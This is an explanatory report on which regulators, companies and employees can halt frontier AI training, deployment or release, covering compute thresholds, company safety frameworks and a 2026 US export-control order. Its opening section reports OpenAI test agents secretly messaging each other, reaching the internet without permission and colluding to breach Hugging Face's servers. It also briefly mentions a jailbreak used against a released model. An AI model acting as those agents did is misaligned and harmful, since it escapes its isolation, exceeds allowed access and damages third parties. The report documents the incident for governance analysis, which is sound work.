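# Who can halt a frontier AI training run? Regulators, companies and employees

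## What does it take to stop a training run?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. A developer produces a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Governments, courts, company boards, outside evaluators and employees all have some influence over what happens to the resulting model. Most of that influence concerns release, when the developer makes the model available to customers or the public. Stopping the training itself has its own costs, and the legal basis for doing so is often weaker.

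### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task on their own, and it intended to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. On 8 July it began launching tens of thousands of them. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and widened their access the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the source of these counts of agents. OpenAI limited that outside inquiry to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical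 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system into some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. It first attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of its strongest, and a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributed most of the activity to an internal research model, about the same scale as GPT-5.6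 Sol, that the company did not intend to release.

A rule whose duties begin at release would never have applied to the main model in the breach. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), by the technology commentator Michael Parekh, relays New York Times reporting that the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release in Europe, and that the breach therefore fell into a grey zone.

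A model may also be more dangerous in testing than after release. OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. It later found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, though nobody outside the company appears to have checked this figure. The trouble began before the tests. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and an agent had reached the internet without permission by 26 May.

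### What a stop means at each stage

Developers reserve chips, electricity and data-centre space long before a training run starts. Stopping a run at this planning stage means that the developer decides not to begin or a regulator refuses to let it. No model exists yet, so no work is wasted, but the developer still owes for the capacity. Anthropic told investors that it expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and that it could not cancel about 80 per cent of this spending or would owe it even if the capacity went unused, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. By November the commitments had reached $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune.

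These sums overstate what a halt to training would cost, because they pay for computing power that a developer could also use to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reported that Anthropic says customer demand exceeds its computing power. The company could therefore presumably sell at least part of what a halt freed up, though customers may eventually leave for a rival that kept training.

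**Pretraining.** The developer then trains the model to predict text and other data across an enormous dataset. The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. To stop, engineers halt the computation and keep a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They can resume from that copy, so a pause delays the run and leaves machines idle, while a permanent stop writes off everything spent on the run so far. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or roughly $33 million a day. That daily figure is a rough upper limit on the value of the computing that a complete one-day halt would leave idle. The cost of a single run can't be worked out from it, because Anthropic treats its computing as one pool and does not disclose how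 it divides it.

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. Many of the tasks involve writing and running code, so at this stage a model can affect systems outside itself. Developers often have several such runs going at once, and a stop may mean ending one of them or postponing the next. OpenAI, which paused some of this training after the breach, reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The model's behaviour can also change during a run. OpenAI reviewed the records of one run that contributed to its internal research model and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on, so an inspection only at the start would have found less of it.

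**Internal deployment.** A developer can use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Staff use it to write code and run experiments, including experiments that shape the next model. Stopping this use means withdrawing access and locking the weights away, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the July attack. This slows research, and the slowdown could become large if developers approach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's filing treats recursive self-improvement as central to its business and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also warns that new models could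 arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

**Release.** To stop a release, the developer withholds a finished model. It has already paid for the training, and it gives up the income from the model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that the company's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A long delay would therefore quickly hurt its finances. The developer still has the model, though, and can keep using it for research unless the order also covers internal deployment.

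**Recall.** A developer can also withdraw a model that customers already use. Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export-control restrictions and restored it on 1 July, a day after the restrictions ended, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written while the models were still offline, distinguishes this from a governed pause in AI development, which would apply to building the next model, take effect before release and follow a rule the developer had accepted in advance. Recall depends on the developer keeping the weights on its own servers. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on its own machines, so no order to the company that trained GLM-5.2 could have switched that copy off.

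### Four conditions for an authority to halt

An authority to halt is an enforceable legal power to order a developer to stop training, internal deployment or release. To stop a training run, a body must know about the run, have a criterion for when to stop it, have the legal power to do so, and be able to enforce the order and verify that the developer has obeyed.

Whoever might halt a run needs to know what is happening in it, not just that it exists. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. A regulator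 that relied on the developer's reports would have learned no more than the managers who wrote them. It would need its own access to the records, or the company would need a duty to pass on raw warnings before anyone senior had decided what they meant.

Lawmakers and developers mostly use two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in FLOP, above which legal duties apply. A developer can estimate the total before the run begins, so it can be required to notify someone in advance, but computation is only a rough measure of danger. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, that is meant to trigger safeguards or a halt. It is more directly related to the harm, but someone has to build enough of the model to measure the ability, and measuring it carries its own risks, as the July tests showed.

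Even a test with specific thresholds can be disputed. Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The damage that Hugging Face described in July was far below those thresholds. It is harder to judge whether the same agents had posed an imminent risk of something much worse, and an official would have had to decide within days, from incomplete logs.

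Proposals to ban or pause recursive self-improvement first face the problem of defining it. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether it would include a developer using a coding agent to improve its training software, or the agent running the experiments and choosing the best results. Lorica is wary of new regulation in general, but the problem exists regardless of that view. He finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide.

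The legal power to stop a training run depends on how a statute is worded. A statute that mentions only deployment lets a developer argue that training falls outside it. Anthropic's draft names development, deployment and internal use separately. Under it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other US agency or officer could suspend any of these activities. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) observes that no single, comprehensive federal law governs the development or deployment of AI in the United States, so any power to halt a run has to come from narrower laws.

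Optimists and pessimists about enforcement seem to be looking at different things. An opinion article in Common Dreams points out that the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and that frontier training needs huge data centres, which gives inspectors somewhere to start. Anthropic has written that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", in a June post quoted by The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. These claims can both be true, because a large data centre is hard to hide but looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To verify a halt, an inspector would probably need to see what the chips were running.

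The order must also arrive in time. The July agents gained administrator-level access about two days after finding working Hugging Face credentials. Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to go to court. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, discussing recent proposals in California and Congress that are not yet law, warns that a statute can authorise a shutdown in one sentence without anyone having tested the procedure.

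### Orders and their substitutes

Penalties and compensation schemes put pressure on a developer, but they don't give anyone the power to halt a run. An order to halt binds the developer while the run is still going, and the developer breaks the law if it carries on. A penalty comes afterwards. The prospect of a fine or a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but the company still decides whether to continue and can treat the penalty as a cost. The Common Dreams article adds that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm once it has happened, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe. This argument is strongest for the worst outcomes, since compensation could make up for much of the harm from a breach on the scale of July's.

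A developer can choose whether to comply with a request. The same is true of the commitment that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, which is voluntary and nonbinding. Publicity can work faster than any of these methods and needs no statute, but someone must first notice a problem. Hugging Face noticed because the agents were inside its servers. Outsiders would have nothing to publish about a dangerous run that stayed within the developer's own systems.

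On 19 July, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's systems, and OpenAI itself began shutting down the tests. The next day, it connected the tests to Hugging Face's disclosure.

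## Does any regulator set a threshold at which training must stop?

Laws in the European Union, South Korea and three US states set thresholds for advanced AI models, but none requires a developer to stop training when a model crosses one. The thresholds determine which developers must notify an authority, assess risks or publish documents, and almost all are based on computation or revenue. Developers themselves define the levels of dangerous ability at which they would withhold a model or stop work on it. The US government has also been developing a capability threshold for skill at cyberattacks, but it is classified and developers take part voluntarily.

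### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That figure remains in the text as amended up to July 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

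The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines "high impact" capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore enter the class because of how it compares with other models, even if no one has shown that it can do a particular kind of harm.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or reasonably foreseeing that it will, but it can continue training after sending the notice, with no waiting period. The notice must include the developer's compute estimate and the method behind it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The duty to notify can begin while the developer is still planning the run, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, secure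 the model against attack and report serious incidents.

The exemption that left the July breach in a grey zone applies to models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Both statements may be right about a model that its developer plans to sell in the EU, because the notification duty then applies from the planning of the run. The rules don't seem to cover a model that the developer intends to keep to itself.

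California, New York and Illinois have adopted nearly identical thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Its developer has heavier duties as a "large frontier developer" if the company and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also covers a company that has only begun training and intends to use that much computation. The law therefore applies from the start of the run, but it does not require the company to get anyone's approval. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out which risks it tests for and how it responds to them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as structured transparency, meant to build evidence for later regulation without freezing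 the technology.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. An amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the amended definition of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could have been a large developer under the original test, but it would not be one now.

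New York's law comes closest to restricting training itself. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about what the model can do, so a developer that files and pays can train a model of any ability.

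Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit, which neither of the other states requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers don't begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A government decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act sets the training-compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The decree also limits coverage to systems that use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The company responsible for such a system must assess and reduce the risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry.

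The 10^26 threshold appeared earlier in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above that amount, including planned runs, to the Commerce Department and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order.

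| Law | Key wording of the trigger | Status in late 2026 | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training computation "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations, or designation by the Commission | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Notify, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations"; for large developers, revenue "in excess of five hundred million dollars" | In force since 1 January 2026 | Report serious incidents and publish a report at release; large developers also assess risks under a published framework |
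| New York RAISE Act | Same wording as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California; large developers also file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations; for large developers, revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Assess, publish and report; large developers also undergo an audit |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus the decree's tests of technology and impact | In force since 22 January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, report the results |
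| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Report training plans and test results |

The EU dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

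### How to estimate the size of a run

A developer can estimate how much computation a training run uses from the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data.

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula omits some smaller computations, but the Commission accepts approximations in a notification if the developer explains them.

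Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the EU threshold but only about a third of California's threshold of 10^26. The developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold with the same model.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Only these active parameters count in the calculation of training compute. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 12 per cent below the EU threshold, even if the model has more than a trillion parameters in total. About four trillion more tokens would put it over the threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts and plan a run that stays just below the threshold.

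The law firm Pinsent Masons cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a challenge to the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model's performance was close to that of the leading American models of the time. The Commission could still have designated such a model, but the automatic presumption would not have applied.

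### What computation misses

Better training methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace had continued for the three years after Executive Order 14110, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need only about 4.4 × 10^24 in October 2026, less than half the EU threshold. The estimate is very uncertain. Its range of 5 to 14 months per halving implies a reduction over three years of between about sixfold and nearly 150-fold.

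Reinforcement learning causes a different problem for thresholds based on training computation. It can improve a model greatly, sometimes with much less computation than it would take to pretrain a larger one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI appears to have put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. A newer, more capable model can therefore fall below a threshold that its predecessor exceeded, although Epoch expected later models to use more computation again.

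The state laws deal with part of this problem by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a run into stages. But the total gives every operation equal weight, whichever stage it belongs to. A developer can also improve a finished model's results by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer, which adds no training computation.

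Fixed thresholds also capture more models as spending grows. The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the EU threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. The higher US threshold, 10^26 FLOP, may also come to capture many more models. Only a handful exceed it now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. By then the threshold could apply to many models well behind the frontier while missing a smaller one that is better at something dangerous.

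### The case for keeping a compute threshold

From January 2027, California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. The department must consider three criteria that are useful for setting a threshold: whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify the result.

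Computation meets these standards fairly well. A regulator can compare the developer's advance estimate with the number of chips the company had and how long it ran them. An ability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and people must agree on which tasks to set and how hard to try to elicit the model's best performance. The model may also do much better later, once someone gives it improved tools.

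A first filter can also be imprecise, because it only has to pick out a group of models small enough for regulators to examine closely. If it includes a harmless model, the developer has some extra work. If it misses a dangerous one, the regulator needs another way to bring that model in, which the Commission's power of designation provides. These mistakes would be far more serious if the same number triggered a halt, because the rule would stop harmless runs and allow some dangerous ones to continue.

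The EU Act also requires the Commission to change the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. It isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down, because cheaper training is a reason to lower it and the growing number of large models behind the frontier is a reason to raise it.

### Who defines a dangerous level of ability?

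Legislators have defined the harm they want to prevent but let companies decide which warning signs to look for. In California, New York and Illinois, large developers write their own safety frameworks. California's law requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law doesn't specify how good at hacking or biology a model must be before it poses such a risk.

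The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher threshold than California's law sets for a catastrophe. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what those safeguards should be.

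The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 matched each capability threshold with a set of required safeguards called an AI Safety Level. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce it. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels.

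The companies' thresholds for AI research show how much these definitions can differ:

- OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.
- Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold at which AI progress over one year would equal two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.
- Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as its example of a substantial acceleration.

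A model that doubled the pace of research could therefore cross the thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level. These measures also all depend on information about a company's own research, which outsiders would struggle to check.

State law gives these private definitions some legal force. California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking a promise to halt in that framework could break the law. But the law lets the developer change the framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could apparently weaken its stopping rule shortly before a model triggered it, if it explained why.

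The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, works similarly. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Arab48 reported. The safety and security chapter requires each developer to define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier its model has not yet reached, and to decide which risks are acceptable. The developer commits to continue with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. This commitment is probably the closest thing to a training halt in any of the regulatory texts, but the developer sets the tiers and makes the first judgment about whether its model has reached one.

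The Code is more specific about who is responsible for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses the requirement that developers assign staff to oversee, own, monitor and provide assurance about risks, and describe these roles in their frameworks. Assigning these roles doesn't determine how much risk is too much. Lorica doesn't think AI companies should write their own rules, though he expects regulators to need their technical advice.

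### The classified US threshold

The US government has gone further than the other regulators by taking responsibility for defining "covered frontier model" itself. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was signed on 2 June 2026 and instructs officials to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides how capable a model must be to meet the definition. Developers can ask whether a model "under development" meets it, so they could get an answer before training is complete.

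Crossing this threshold does not halt a model's training or release. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, which officials shortened after the industry objected, according to Slaughter and May. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

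The deadline for the threshold was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA's director has set a precise threshold or how any model compares with it. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only the most advanced American products, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

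Semafor's columnist is fairly relaxed about the secrecy. He argues that the science of AI safety is too young for the government to have a reliable test to hide, and that officials would naturally want to keep early knowledge of a model's cyber capabilities private because it has strategic value. This is a reasonable case for classifying the tests but a weaker one for hiding the threshold, since developers need to know the threshold to plan for it.

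De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that officials could publish a computing or capability threshold so developers know whether they face a review, but keep the detailed tests secret. She points out that the US has for decades published technical limits in its export controls, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A threshold based on computation alone would miss an efficient model with strong hacking skills, so the government would still need a way to require reviews of models below it.

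## What can the US federal government stop today?

The US federal government has once forced a developer to withdraw frontier models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. No federal agency is known to have ordered a developer to stop training, and no federal statute clearly gives any agency that power. Officials have more influence over the release of models, and in June they also used it to obtain promises about later ones.

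### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two models have similar technical foundations, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version, with restrictions on sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

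Three days after the release, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. The requirement would last until the department sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

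Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer and left its other models online. Americans lost access because the deadline was so short, although the letter did not prohibit them from using either model. A company that already checked its customers' citizenship could have continued to serve Americans.

### Stated and reported reasons

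Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both reports can be true if Lutnick named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

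The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described it. According to Sacks, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and by his account it refused.

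Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, so applying the same standard industry-wide would stop almost all new releases. It still supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions.

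A third explanation is a report, mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm or deny to a House committee in July that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. Outsiders would need that assessment and the jailbreak report to judge whether the danger was as serious as Sacks claimed. If officials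 did approve Fable 5 before its release, they must either have learned something new within three days or changed their minds about what they already knew.

### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the list covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

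Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The dispute was over two released models, but the commitment on protocols also gave the department some influence over models that Anthropic had not yet released.

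### From the statute to the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and a company checks whether its product needs a licence for a particular destination or buyer.

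BIS can bypass the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a named kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Broader public restrictions often follow. BIS had never used a letter as widely as it did in June, when it covered every foreign national in the world instead of a few suspect buyers.

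Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using a rule about countries such as China and Russia to require licences for every foreign person regardless of country.

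Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the steps that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology, including public notice and consultation with other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told the House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters don't need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give to licence applications. This doesn't obviously answer the members' question, which was about how the department identifies a technology.

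### Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic runs its models on its own servers. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the servers. The June order depended on treating this exchange as an export.

Part of the argument depends on the deemed export rule. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer in the next office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies only when the company releases "technology" or source code to the foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who types a prompt receives neither. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an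 export, and Mayer Brown points out that these opinions were still on the bureau's website.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read this as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill is only moderate evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

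The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory might eventually obtain much of the technology through distillation, by training its own model on enough of the model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the regulations still don't treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. If that slow extraction doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should. The comparison helps less with users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export, although Anthropic would not be sending the model anywhere.

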